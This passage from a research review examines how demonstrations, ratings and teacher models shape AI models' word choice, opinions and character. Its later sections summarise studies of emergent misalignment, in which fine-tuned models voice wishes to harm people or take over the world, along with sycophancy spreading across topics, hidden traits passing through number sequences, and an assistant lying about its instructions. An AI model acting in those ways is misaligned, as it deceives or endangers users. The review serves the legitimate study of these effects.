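Assistant training made "delve" eight times as common in Llama 2 and six times as common in Llama 3.1, which seems to fit Hern's explanation, but the increase per 100,000 pairs was larger in Llama 3.1, which goes against it. One more "delve" from the Llama 2 base model would have halved the eightfold increase. The 95 percent confidence interval for that increase runs from about 1 to 360 times, and the interval for Llama 3.1 from 1.3 to 55 times. Each use of a word normally belongs to two pairs, so there may be even fewer uses of "delve" than pairs containing it. Chooi draws no conclusion from these counts. A researcher would need about 800,000 words from each model, more than three times as many as Chooi collected, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 3 to 6 per 100,000.

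### Do raters prefer the overused words?

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020. "Delves", for example, rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words. Juzek and Ward found no sign that these words were especially common in any one variety of English, although most of their samples had only about a million words.

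They then showed 201 people in India pairs of abstracts, one with the words and one without, and asked them to choose between the two. Overall, participants showed no significant preference. They tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. Juzek and Ward also suspect that forcing ChatGPT to use particular words made some of the abstracts worse.

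In the follow-up study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) avoided this problem. They first compared the base and assistant versions of a small Llama 3.2 model to find words that assistant training had made more common. "Nuanced", for instance, had risen from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They then had the assistant version write hundreds of abstracts from the same keywords, and paired abstracts that used many of these words with abstracts that used few. They left out any abstract containing one of the 21 best-known words, so the study did not test "delve".

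The researchers recruited 400 people, 90 percent of them in Africa, from countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines. After they excluded nearly half for careless or hurried work, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants preferred the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4 percent of the time.

Juzek and Ward report that this preference is highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, even though each participant judged up to 20 pairs and all the ratings concerned the same 30 pairs. They also fitted a mixed model with random effects for people and pairs, but the published test of that model compares the average with zero, not with one half. The model's results imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, twice what it would be if the ratings were independent. With that standard error, the preference is only 1.5 standard errors above 50 percent,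 so it could easily be due to chance.

A real preference of this size could still matter. Juzek and Ward cite research in which slight preferences in the ratings for features such as bold type and emoji caused large changes in the trained model. But neither of their studies can separate the effect of the annotators' origin from the effect of the task. People in Lagos may like these words because the words are common in the English they know. Anyone who skims unfamiliar abstracts may also treat impressive words as a sign of quality. Age is another possibility, because annotators tend to be young and most of the words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT.

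To tell these explanations apart, researchers could recruit people of similar ages in Nigeria and the United States and randomly assign half of each group to rate abstracts and half to write them. If raters from both countries prefer the words but writers from both rarely use them, the rating task is more likely the cause. If Nigerian writers use the words more than American writers do, nationality probably matters.

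### Demonstrations and ratings as sources of style

Juzek and Ward attribute the difference between the two Llama versions mainly to ratings, because they knew of no evidence that fine-tuning on demonstrations (SFT) makes models overuse words. Later work suggests that demonstrations may matter just as much. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) applied a technique for removing AI-like style to models after each stage of training, and measured how much it reduced detection by Pangram, a program that identifies AI-written text. The reduction was generally largest for models that had just completed SFT. Results were mixed for scientific abstracts, the kind of text Juzek and Ward studied. The reduction after SFT was 59 points for a family of models based on Llama but only 9 points for OLMo, whose reduction after preference optimization was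 22 points.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared four base models with their assistant versions and found no significant difference in how far their style diverged from a baseline. Four pairs are too few to rule out a difference. The overall divergence can also stay the same while individual habits change, as the use of em dashes did in Llama 3.1.

AI models overuse certain words in other languages as well as English. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini complete sentences from news articles and compared the results with the original endings. Verbs meaning "emphasize" were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. An English dialect cannot directly explain a preference for a Czech verb, though Juzek suggests that preferences learned from English feedback may carry over to other languages. Companies' own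 training choices probably matter too. GPT's ranking of overused English words correlated at 0.85 with that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku but only 0.46 with that of Google's Gemini.

### Individual habits that a model can learn

Dialect is only one part of a writer's style. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* tested whether a model can learn individuals' habits, using the sentence pairs that VariErr's four annotators labeled and explained. It first reduced the influence of each pair's content, then trained a classifier to identify the annotator. The classifier was right 57 percent of the time when given one label and explanation, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and 96 percent when given an average of 50.

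A small intraclass correlation would produce this pattern. If writers account for 10 percent of the variance in a feature of single texts, they account for about 85 percent of the variance in writers' averages over 50 texts on different prompts. A reviewer who reads a few demonstrations may therefore notice nothing unusual about a writer, even if the writer's habits are consistent enough for a model to learn.

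The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each annotator's work, then gave groups of the copies' outputs to a classifier trained on the human texts. On average, the classifier assigned a probability of 0.85 to the right annotator, compared with 0.24 for outputs from the model before fine-tuning. A language model asked to match single outputs to annotators was right only 30 percent of the time. Fine-tuning had given the copies recognizable habits, but these were hard to see in a single output.

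These results do not show that an assistant trained on many writers would keep each person's habits. A single model trained on all four annotators' work, with an ID marking whose work was whose, distinguished them much less clearly. An ordinary assistant is trained without such IDs, so its writers' habits probably blend unless one person dominates the data or a particular subject. Four annotators are also too few to show how distinctive writers usually are, and some of what identified them was their choice of labels rather than their prose.

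### Consistency across demonstrations

Developers have sometimes tried to remove differences between writers. *LIMA* kept the style of answers consistent across its 1,000 demonstrations. It argued that base models already have the knowledge they need and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them a style of response. *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested the value of consistency by fine-tuning a Llama 3 model on three sets of answers to the same LIMA prompts. People wrote the first set, GPT-3.5 rewrote those answers for the second, and it wrote its own for the third.

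| Demonstrations | Spread in vocabulary variety | Helpfulness rating | Wins against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 20.5 | 3.86 | 1.9% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 18.4 | 3.79 | 3.6% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 16.1 | 3.91 | 5.7% |

The more consistent sets produced better assistants, even though GPT-4 had rated all three sets about equally helpful. But on programming questions, a weaker model's answers, which were consistent but often wrong, worked no better than human answers.

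Li and colleagues then built a tool that selects demonstrations with a consistent style. OLMo 7B won 5.6 percent of comparisons after training on 5,000 demonstrations it selected, compared with 3.9 percent after training on all 320,000. When every answer already came from GPT-3.5, the tool helped only slightly.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of consistency. GPT-3.5's answers were more alike, but they also sounded more like a chatbot, and another language model judged which assistant won. The selection tool had learned to favor answers that resembled GPT-3.5's. A cleaner test would compare demonstrations that 40 people write in their own styles with demonstrations the same people write after agreeing on a common style.

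*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) is a later, much larger study of more than 1,000 fine-tuned models. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model, consistently predicted how well fine-tuning worked. If developers therefore select demonstrations that have low perplexity under base models, they will probably discard more work by people whose English is rare online.

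A developer can get a consistent style without relying on a single writer. It could standardize the features it chooses, such as layout and tone, and still assign several writers to each subject.

### A randomized version of the natural experiment

Chooi proposes training identical base models with annotators from different English-speaking populations. A developer could hire 40 writers in Nigeria and 40 in the United States, give them the same guideline and prompts, and randomly divide each pool into eight groups of five. It would then train three models with different seeds on each group's demonstrations, or 48 models in all.

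Differences between groups from the same country would provide the standard error that the natural experiment lacks. If groups and seeds vary as much as in the earlier invented example of eight groups, the standard error of the gap between countries would be 2 percentage points. The experiment would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 6 points in the share of answers that contain a contraction. Unlike "delve", contractions are common enough to serve as a main outcome.

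Every writer should answer some of the prompts in their own name before seeing the guideline. These answers would replace Chooi's two collections of text and remove the differences in subject. The developer cannot randomize where people come from, so a gap between the countries could still reflect age or education. That may not matter to a company deciding where to hire, but a researcher interested in dialect would have to recruit pools of writers that are similar in other respects.

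To separate the effects of demonstrations and ratings, the developer would also have several random groups of raters in each country judge the same pairs of answers. It would then train two copies of each of the 48 models further, one on a Nigerian group's ratings and the other on an American group's. Comparing models trained on the same ratings but different demonstrations would show how much of the writers' influence remains after preference optimization, and comparing the two copies of each model would show what the raters add.

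The result would apply only to the guideline used. If that guideline banned contractions, the two pools might write almost identically, and the experiment would miss a difference that would appear under a looser guideline.

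## Evidence that assistants take on beliefs and character from demonstrations

There is better evidence that assistants pick up opinions from demonstrations than that they pick up contractions, although opinions are harder to count. Researchers have trained the same base models on different demonstrations and compared the resulting opinions.

### Two datasets, two sets of opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned four base models, two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, on two public datasets. At regular points during training, they asked each model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics. The questions call for a value judgment, such as whether a country should stop immigration. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked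 100 answers by hand and found 92 percent agreement with GPT-4o.

| | WildChat | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prompts | Real users | An OpenAI model, starting from 175 examples by people |
| Source of the answers | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model |
| Training examples | 255,751 | 46,801 |
| Main stance in the relevant examples | Neutral (72.3%) | Supportive (67%) |
| Change in neutral answers on immigration, Llama-3-3B | +0.38 | +0.01 |

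During training on WildChat, the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers about immigration nearly reached its peak within the first 9 percent of training, or about 69,000 conversations, which is more than Alpaca contains in total. The researchers first saved the model at roughly that point, so the change may have been even faster. During training on Alpaca, the neutral share hardly changed, but the supportive share rose by 0.15.

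These figures allow a rough guess at the pass-through ratio. At most 33 percent of Alpaca's relevant examples can be neutral, so the two datasets differ by at least 39 percentage points. The models trained on them differed by 37 points, which gives a ratio of no more than about 0.94. But the dataset figures cover all 11 topics and the model figures cover only immigration, so the ratio for immigration could be quite different.

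The contrast also can't be attributed to the writers alone, because the datasets differ in their prompts and size. Almost any writer would give a supportive answer when asked to list the benefits of recycling, while a user who asks a chatbot whether abortion is wrong invites a cautious answer. To isolate the writers' effect, a researcher could have both OpenAI models answer the same prompts and train on equal numbers of their answers.

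A "neutral" response can also be either a refusal or a balanced discussion. Bhatia and colleagues looked more closely at 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62 percent were refusals and 38 percent discussed the issue in a balanced way. Llama-3-3B may therefore have learned to decline questions about immigration more than it learned to weigh both sides. A developer that wants balance should count refusals separately from balanced answers.

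### What preference optimization adds

Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference optimization to the fine-tuned models and concluded that this rarely changed the models' values much, though their figures are less clear-cut. After training on UltraFeedback, a popular set of preferred and rejected answers, the share of answers supporting action on climate change rose by between 0.01 and 0.27, depending on the method. On immigration, the largest rise in support was 0.18, slightly more than SFT on Alpaca had produced in Llama-3-3B.

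The shifts were probably limited because the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually take similar positions and differ mainly in length, tone and style. To test this, the researchers had a language model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then labeled either all the supportive answers or all the opposing ones as preferred.

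With these pairs, direct preference optimization changed opinions substantially. Starting from Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, it raised support for abortion by 0.84 when supportive answers counted as better, and opposition by 0.90 when opposing answers did. Reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, changed no stance on abortion by more than 0.01. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effect to the penalty that keeps the model close to its SFT version, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

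Demonstrations therefore set many of an assistant's opinions by default, but later training can overwrite them. To judge whether its writers' opinions will survive that training, a developer can check how often the preferred and rejected answers disagree in substance.

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between the two stages using prompts that describe the person answering, for example as someone who likes taking risks. Each description shifts the model's answers. In three families of models, direct preference optimization mostly strengthened or weakened all these shifts together, so multiplying the earlier shifts by a single number removed 69 to 78 percent of the error from assuming no change. For SFT, a single number removed only 3 to 37 percent, because training affected some descriptions much more than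 others. The contrast also appeared in OLMo 3, where the two stages changed the shifts by similar amounts, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because small changes are easier to approximate this way.

### Political slant in data and models

Most developers do not publish their demonstrations, but the data behind OLMo 3 is open. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* used language models to classify 144,927 documents from OLMo 3's SFT dataset. The models labeled 2.27 percent as left-leaning and 0.36 percent as right-leaning, a ratio of about six to one. In the main text collection used to train the base model, the shares were 3.84 and 2.17 percent. The SFT data thus had a smaller share of politically leaning documents, but a larger proportion of those leaned left.

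The researchers also measured the models' own positions with 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They collected 30 answers to each of 72 versions of every statement. The 0.88 correlation between data and models mentioned earlier is an average over seven model-dataset pairs. For OLMo 3's SFT model and its SFT data, the correlation was 0.96.

This does not show that OLMo 3 got its politics from the people or models who wrote the demonstrations. Before SFT, the base model's positions already had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with the text it had learned from. All the datasets also leaned the same way on each of the eight policy issues. The SFT data would therefore have matched the model's positions fairly well even if the model had learned nothing from it.

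A more informative analysis would compare how much OLMo 3's positions changed during SFT on each issue. On five of the eight issues, the SFT data took a significantly stronger position than the base models' training text. If demonstrations shaped the model's politics, its positions should have strengthened most on those five. Eight issues would still be too few for a precise answer. Base models also often fail to follow questionnaire instructions, which makes their positions look weak, so SFT could strengthen the measured positions just by teaching the model to answer the question.

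*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* compared models' answers about 32 US Supreme Court cases with documents about the same cases. It found no significant correlation with post-training data, which seems to be evidence against assistants taking on beliefs from demonstrations. For two versions of OLMo, an earlier model in the same series, the correlations with the base model's training text were 0.57 and 0.63.

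However, the SFT dataset contained relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases, and the preference dataset for only 10. With 15 cases, a correlation must reach about 0.51 to be statistically significant, and with 10 cases about 0.63. Even if the SFT data had a true correlation of 0.57 with the model's answers, a test on 15 cases would miss it about 40 percent of the time. Estimating a position from a few documents is also imprecise, which makes any correlation look weaker. The result is therefore compatible with the demonstrations having no influence or a substantial one.

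### From one topic to others

A trait that writers show on one topic can also appear in the assistant's answers on other topics. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models' answers then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Other researchers have produced similar effects by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

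Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that this spread often follows a simple rule. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on those and other topics, such as cooking and home repairs. They did the same for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), training the models on sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions. For each combination, they varied settings such as the learning rate, the amount of data and the length of training.

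Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the share of answers that show the trait on the topic used in training, and $p_{\text{out}}$ the share on another topic. The rule is

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

The probit function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. It turns 50 percent into 0, 90 percent into about 1.28 and 10 percent into about −1.28. The intercept $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$ depend on the pair of topics.

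Suppose $\alpha$ is −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.6 for medicine and cooking. If half of the model's medical answers are unsafe, the right-hand side is −0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = −0.5. Converting this back gives 31 percent, so the model should give unsafe advice in about 31 percent of its answers about cooking. Other starting points give:

| Unsafe answers on medicine | Predicted unsafe answers on cooking |
|---|---|
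| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 61% |

Each extra percentage point on medicine adds about half a point on cooking between the first two rows, and about three quarters of a point between the last two. A developer that measured how far a weak trait spread would therefore underestimate how much further a strong one would spread.

### How reliable the rule is

Mukherjee and colleagues plotted 14 pairs of topics, and in each the line explained at least 90 percent of the variance in the transformed shares across all five models. However, each line was tested on the same models it was fitted to. When the researchers predicted each model from a line fitted to the others, the median share of variance explained was 94 percent for sycophancy but only 67 percent for unsafe advice.

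Some models also depart from the shared line. After training on extreme sports, OLMo 3 had a slope of 0.16 for medical advice, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. Unsafe advice therefore spread to medicine much less readily in OLMo 3. A developer should estimate the line for its own model before relying on it.

Common ways to make training gentler did not change the slope much. They reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the trait. Updating only the last few layers of the network did help. When the researchers trained three layers at a time on medical advice, the slope for home repairs was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, because the trait spread so easily that the models were about as sycophantic on new topics as on the one used in training.

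In these experiments, every training answer showed the trait. In a real project, other writers' demonstrations would cover other topics and might keep the trait from spreading. Hedging may also spread differently from unsafe advice. A developer could test both possibilities by training models on hedged answers to medical questions, with and without ordinary demonstrations on other topics.

### Inferring a character from its answers

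*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, offers an explanation, based on how base models learn, for why training on bad code would make a model hostile. To predict how a story or an online argument continues, a base model has to represent the people in it, including their knowledge, goals and temper. Marks and colleagues argue that later training selects and refines one such character, the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with this character.

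On this view, each demonstration is evidence about who the Assistant is. A person who inserts security flaws into someone's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general. We can write the idea as Bayes' rule. For two possible characters $c_1$ and $c_2$, a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$,

$$\frac{P(c_1 \mid x,y)}{P(c_2 \mid x,y)} = \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} \times \frac{P(y \mid x,c_1)}{P(y \mid x,c_2)}.$$

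Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the Assistant is reckless rather than careful, and a reckless character is 20 times as likely as a careful one to recommend a dangerous dose. After one demonstration of such a recommendation, the odds are 20 to 99, or a probability of 17 percent. After a second, they are 400 to 99, or 80 percent. Training adjusts a network in small steps and does not literally apply this formula, but the example shows how a narrow habit could have broad effects. It also suggests that a habit should stay narrow if both characters are equally likely to have it. If reckless and careful people use bulleted lists equally often, a demonstration with a list does not change the odds.

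The explanation fits several odd results that Marks and colleagues collect. Models trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. And training on the same insecure code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned if the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code. Someone who writes flawed code on request is following instructions, so the code isn't a sign of malice.

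This could matter for ordinary guidelines, such as one that requires the assistant to keep its operating instructions secret. Writers could have the assistant say that it has no such instructions, or that it can't reveal them. Both answers protect the secret, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that demonstrations of the first answer would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. The same reasoning might explain why, in Anthropic's experiments, demonstrations that discussed ethical reasons reduced misbehavior more than demonstrations that showed only the right choice.

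### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers have also looked for characters in the network's internal activity. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control character traits. According to Marks and colleagues, patterns for traits such as malice and sycophancy respond to prompt instructions and training data. They also describe a pattern in GPT-4o that became more active in misaligned versions of the model and was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters.

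In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four openly available models. Strengthening a single pattern made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. Adjusting such patterns made misaligned models behave almost normally again. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to the patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

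Changing a pattern by hand shows that it can cause misalignment, but not that training works the same way. Repairing already misaligned models provides better evidence, because it suggests that the pattern was helping to maintain their behavior. However, Vetter and colleagues found that the meaning of the training text did not fully explain the effect. The structure of the answers, or phrasing typical of language models, was also important.

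Researchers may also find familiar characters partly because those are the easiest patterns to recognize. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this problem and are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the Assistant character explains.

### Rival explanations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a model behaves worst on prompts that resemble its training data, rather than switching to an evil character. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully and measured how far the base model's internal activity on each one was from its average on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models and had GPT-5.4 rate how evil the answers were.

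Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data usually produced more evil answers. The relationship is probably weaker for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged scores in groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the noise, and reported the network layer that gave the best result. For the three datasets of bad advice, prompts that gave the model more freedom also tended to be closer to the training data, which might explain part of the effect.

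Two further findings are harder to explain if the model has taken on a single evil character. When Li and colleagues changed the format of the training data but kept its content, for example by turning medical advice into computer code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5 percent. They also compared the directions in which different datasets shifted a model's internal activity. In OLMo 3, bad medical advice and risky financial advice produced similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical, and 0 means unrelated). For bad medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. If both datasets had given the model the same evil character, their directions should have been more alike.

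Marks and colleagues could reply that there are many kinds of bad character. Insecure code might suggest a saboteur, and bad medical advice might suggest a quack. That would explain the different directions, but it makes their theory harder to disprove, because almost any result could fit some character.

Both explanations may be partly right. Distance could predict where a trait appears, while the inferred character determines what other traits come with it. Explicit requests for insecure code can't separate the two explanations, because they make the training prompts less like ordinary ones and also make the code innocent. A researcher could separate the effects by adding a request of similar length that makes the behavior look worse, such as "Please make sure this code is secure". If distance matters, both requests should reduce the spread by about the same amount. If character matters,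 insecure code should cause more spread when the user has asked for security.

Other researchers propose that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to portray characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that the model becomes worse at keeping characters distinct and coherent, as well as shifting towards darker ones. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses another possibility, that broad misbehavior is an easy solution for training to reach. A model may need to change less to give bad advice on every topic than to give it on only one.

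These theories suggest different precautions for a developer. If distance matters most, the developer should test topics close to the unusual demonstrations. If character matters most, the developer should ask what kind of person would write those demonstrations, then test for that person's other likely traits, even on distant topics.

### Why surveys have no counterpart

In a survey, an interviewer who misreads the question about income distorts the answers about income. The estimate of how many people own their homes remains unaffected, because researchers calculate it only from the answers about home ownership. For $n$ respondents, the average for question $q$ is

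$$\bar y_q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_{iq},$$

and no answer to any other question appears in the formula.

Asking one survey question can change the answers to another, as when a question about American reporters made people more willing to let in communist reporters. This effect occurs in the respondent's mind and changes the recorded answers to the second question. An error can also spread when a statistician uses some answers to fill in missing ones, but only through a formula the statistician chose. Survey theory therefore doesn't need to explain how faulty answers to one question could change the estimate for another question whose own answers are sound.

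A language model uses the same parameters for every topic, so a demonstration about medicine can change how the assistant talks about cooking. If the assistant picks up a trait this way, an investigator who checks only the cooking demonstrations may find nothing wrong. Some traits can even pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them, such as sequences of numbers.

The pass-through ratio therefore has to become a table of ratios, with an entry for every pair of topics:

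$$R_{ba} = \frac{\Delta A_b}{\Delta D_a}.$$

Here $\Delta D_a$ is the change in the trait in demonstrations on topic $a$, and $\Delta A_b$ is the resulting change in the assistant's answers on topic $b$. In a survey, every entry for two different topics would be zero. In the invented example of medicine and cooking, suppose the share of unsafe demonstrations on medicine rises from 10 to 50 percent, and the share of unsafe medical answers from the assistant rises by the same amount. The ratio is then 1 for medicine and about 0.5 for cooking.

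To estimate these ratios, a developer has to change the demonstrations on one topic at a time. Random assignment across all topics cannot show how traits spread. If cautious writers answer both medical and cooking prompts, a model trained on their answers may hedge about cooking because of either set of demonstrations. The developer could train some models on one group's medical demonstrations and others on a second group's, keep everything else the same, and test every model on every topic.

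With three models per version and the seed variance from the earlier example, this experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points on a given topic. If the two groups' medical demonstrations differed by 20 points, the developer could detect a ratio of 0.5 for cooking but would probably miss one of 0.2.

Mistakes in demonstrations are also harder to undo when their influence spreads to other topics. A developer that discovers bad medical demonstrations can stop the assistant from answering medical questions, but the demonstrations will still influence its answers on other topics until the developer trains the model again. A survey organization, by contrast, can leave a badly worded question out of the results.

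## When the demonstration writer is a language model

A language model wrote every answer in the two datasets that Bhatia and colleagues compared. Researchers call a model that writes training data a teacher, and a model trained on that data a student. The teacher is the demonstration writer, and the instructions in its prompt are its guidelines. OLMo 2, for example, learned partly from responses by OpenAI's GPT-4o, as Jang, Kim and colleagues note in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026).

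### A dataset with one writer

If one teacher writes all the demonstrations, the mixed model has no second writer to compare it with. For the $k$th answer to prompt $j$, the model becomes

$$y_{1jk} = (\mu + w_1) + \big(p_j + (wp)_{1j}\big) + e_{1jk}.$$

An investigator can estimate only the sums in brackets from the data, not their separate terms. If the teacher averages three hedges per answer, other writers might also average three, or they might average one. Adding prompts does not separate the terms, and having the teacher answer each prompt again measures only the residual $e$. What would have been variance between writers is now a bias in the whole dataset, so an investigator cannot estimate an intraclass correlation (ICC) or detect the bias from that dataset alone.

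The remedy is to use several teachers and assign prompts to them at random. This is much easier with models than with people because every model can answer every prompt. The developer can compare the teachers directly, then randomly pick one teacher's answer to each prompt for training.

Models also make guidelines easier to test, because a model can start afresh with each prompt. A developer can have one teacher model answer 1,000 prompts under both versions of a guideline. With the variances from the earlier split-ballot example, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.05 hedges per answer, compared with 0.32 for 40 people who wrote the same number of demonstrations. The result applies only to that teacher, because another model might react differently to the same wording.

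Few suitable teachers exist, so a developer can't estimate precisely how much they differ. With five teachers, a 95 percent confidence interval for the variance between them runs from about 0.4 to 8 times the estimate, no matter how many prompts they answer. Versions of one model are not independent writers, and models from different companies may not be either, since they may have learned from each other's outputs. To find habits that all the teachers share, the developer should also have people answer a few hundred of the prompts, chosen at random.

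### Identifying the teacher from the student

If a student model picks up its teacher model's habits, its answers should show which teacher it had. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early model, on answers from each of five teachers. Comparing the student's text with each teacher's for overall similarity identified the teacher little better than guessing.

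Grammar was more informative. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old dog slept" became determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They then trained a classifier on the most common four-word patterns in the teachers' texts and applied it to the students' texts. It was 51 to 71 percent accurate on seven datasets, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for three of the datasets. A classifier based on short phrases scored 44 to 68 percent, but did slightly better than the grammar classifier on Alpaca, the dataset most like ordinary demonstrations.

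Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by using an earlier version of the student. They scored each candidate teacher's answers $y$ by

$$\ell_R(y) - \ell_S(y),$$

where $\ell_S$ is the student's average loss per token and $\ell_R$ is the earlier version's. Subtracting the student's loss from the earlier version's removes the advantage of teachers whose text is easy for any model to predict. The method chose the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19 students. Using the student's loss alone, it was right 29 percent of the time for one teacher and never for the other two.

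An outsider may not have that earlier version, and other developers may have trained the student further since. Jang and colleagues studied 12 public models descended from two students of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Ten had been trained further without any new R1 answers. The researchers compared recurring grammatical patterns, allowing for similarities among the candidate teachers. They identified R1 as the teacher for all 12 models on each of four sets of prompts.

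Rawat and colleagues' method matched this on math prompts when it had the right earlier version. It identified only 3 of the 12 when the "earlier" version had already learned from R1. Even with the right version, it identified none on one set of conversational prompts and 4 on another.

Jang and colleagues' result suggests that a writer's sentence patterns can persist through reinforcement learning. But all 12 models share one teacher and descend from two students, so they provide much less evidence than 12 independent cases would.

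*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) tested whether a classifier could tell which model had written a text, which is a different task from identifying which model a student model learned from. With one model from each of eight families, the classifier was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. It was still right 56 percent of the time after a language model had paraphrased the texts and the researchers had removed formatting and punctuation.

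The classifier could also tell three students from their own teachers, with accuracies of 75, 78 and more than 99 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Students can therefore keep recognizable habits without becoming copies of their teachers.

### Learning a trait from numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can also pick up a trait that readers cannot see in the teacher's text. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

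1. A system prompt, which gives a model standing instructions, tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any continuation that contains anything besides numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

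The student often names the cat. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with other traits and models. A Qwen student whose teacher favored Donald Trump named him in 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a control student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Even in Qwen, students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals.

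The researchers trained five students for each trait, all on the same set of numbers. Nief and colleagues found that generating a new set changes the result much more than training another student on the old one, so the published confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

### Why related models matter

The effect is usually strongest when the teacher and the student start from the same model. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher got its trait from fine-tuning that changed the shared parameters by a small amount $\delta$. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on number prompts respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Multiplying this movement by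 the teacher's own change gives

$$\delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, even though the prompts concern only numbers. If that change also gave the teacher a preference for cats, the student may pick it up. The argument doesn't hold if the student starts with different parameters, because the same change could have a different effect on those parameters.

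The teacher and student models do not strictly need to be related, however. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small Pythia models on numbers generated by teacher models with a favorite animal. They counted the students that gave this animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
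|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The medians leave out students that failed to beat every control, so they understate the advantage of using the same model. Some of the strongest transfer between different models also came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

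Hidden traits may pass especially easily between versions of a model that share a starting point. This matters to developers who use older versions of their own model as teachers, as Beam's developers often did.

### Is it an artifact of cheap fine-tuning?

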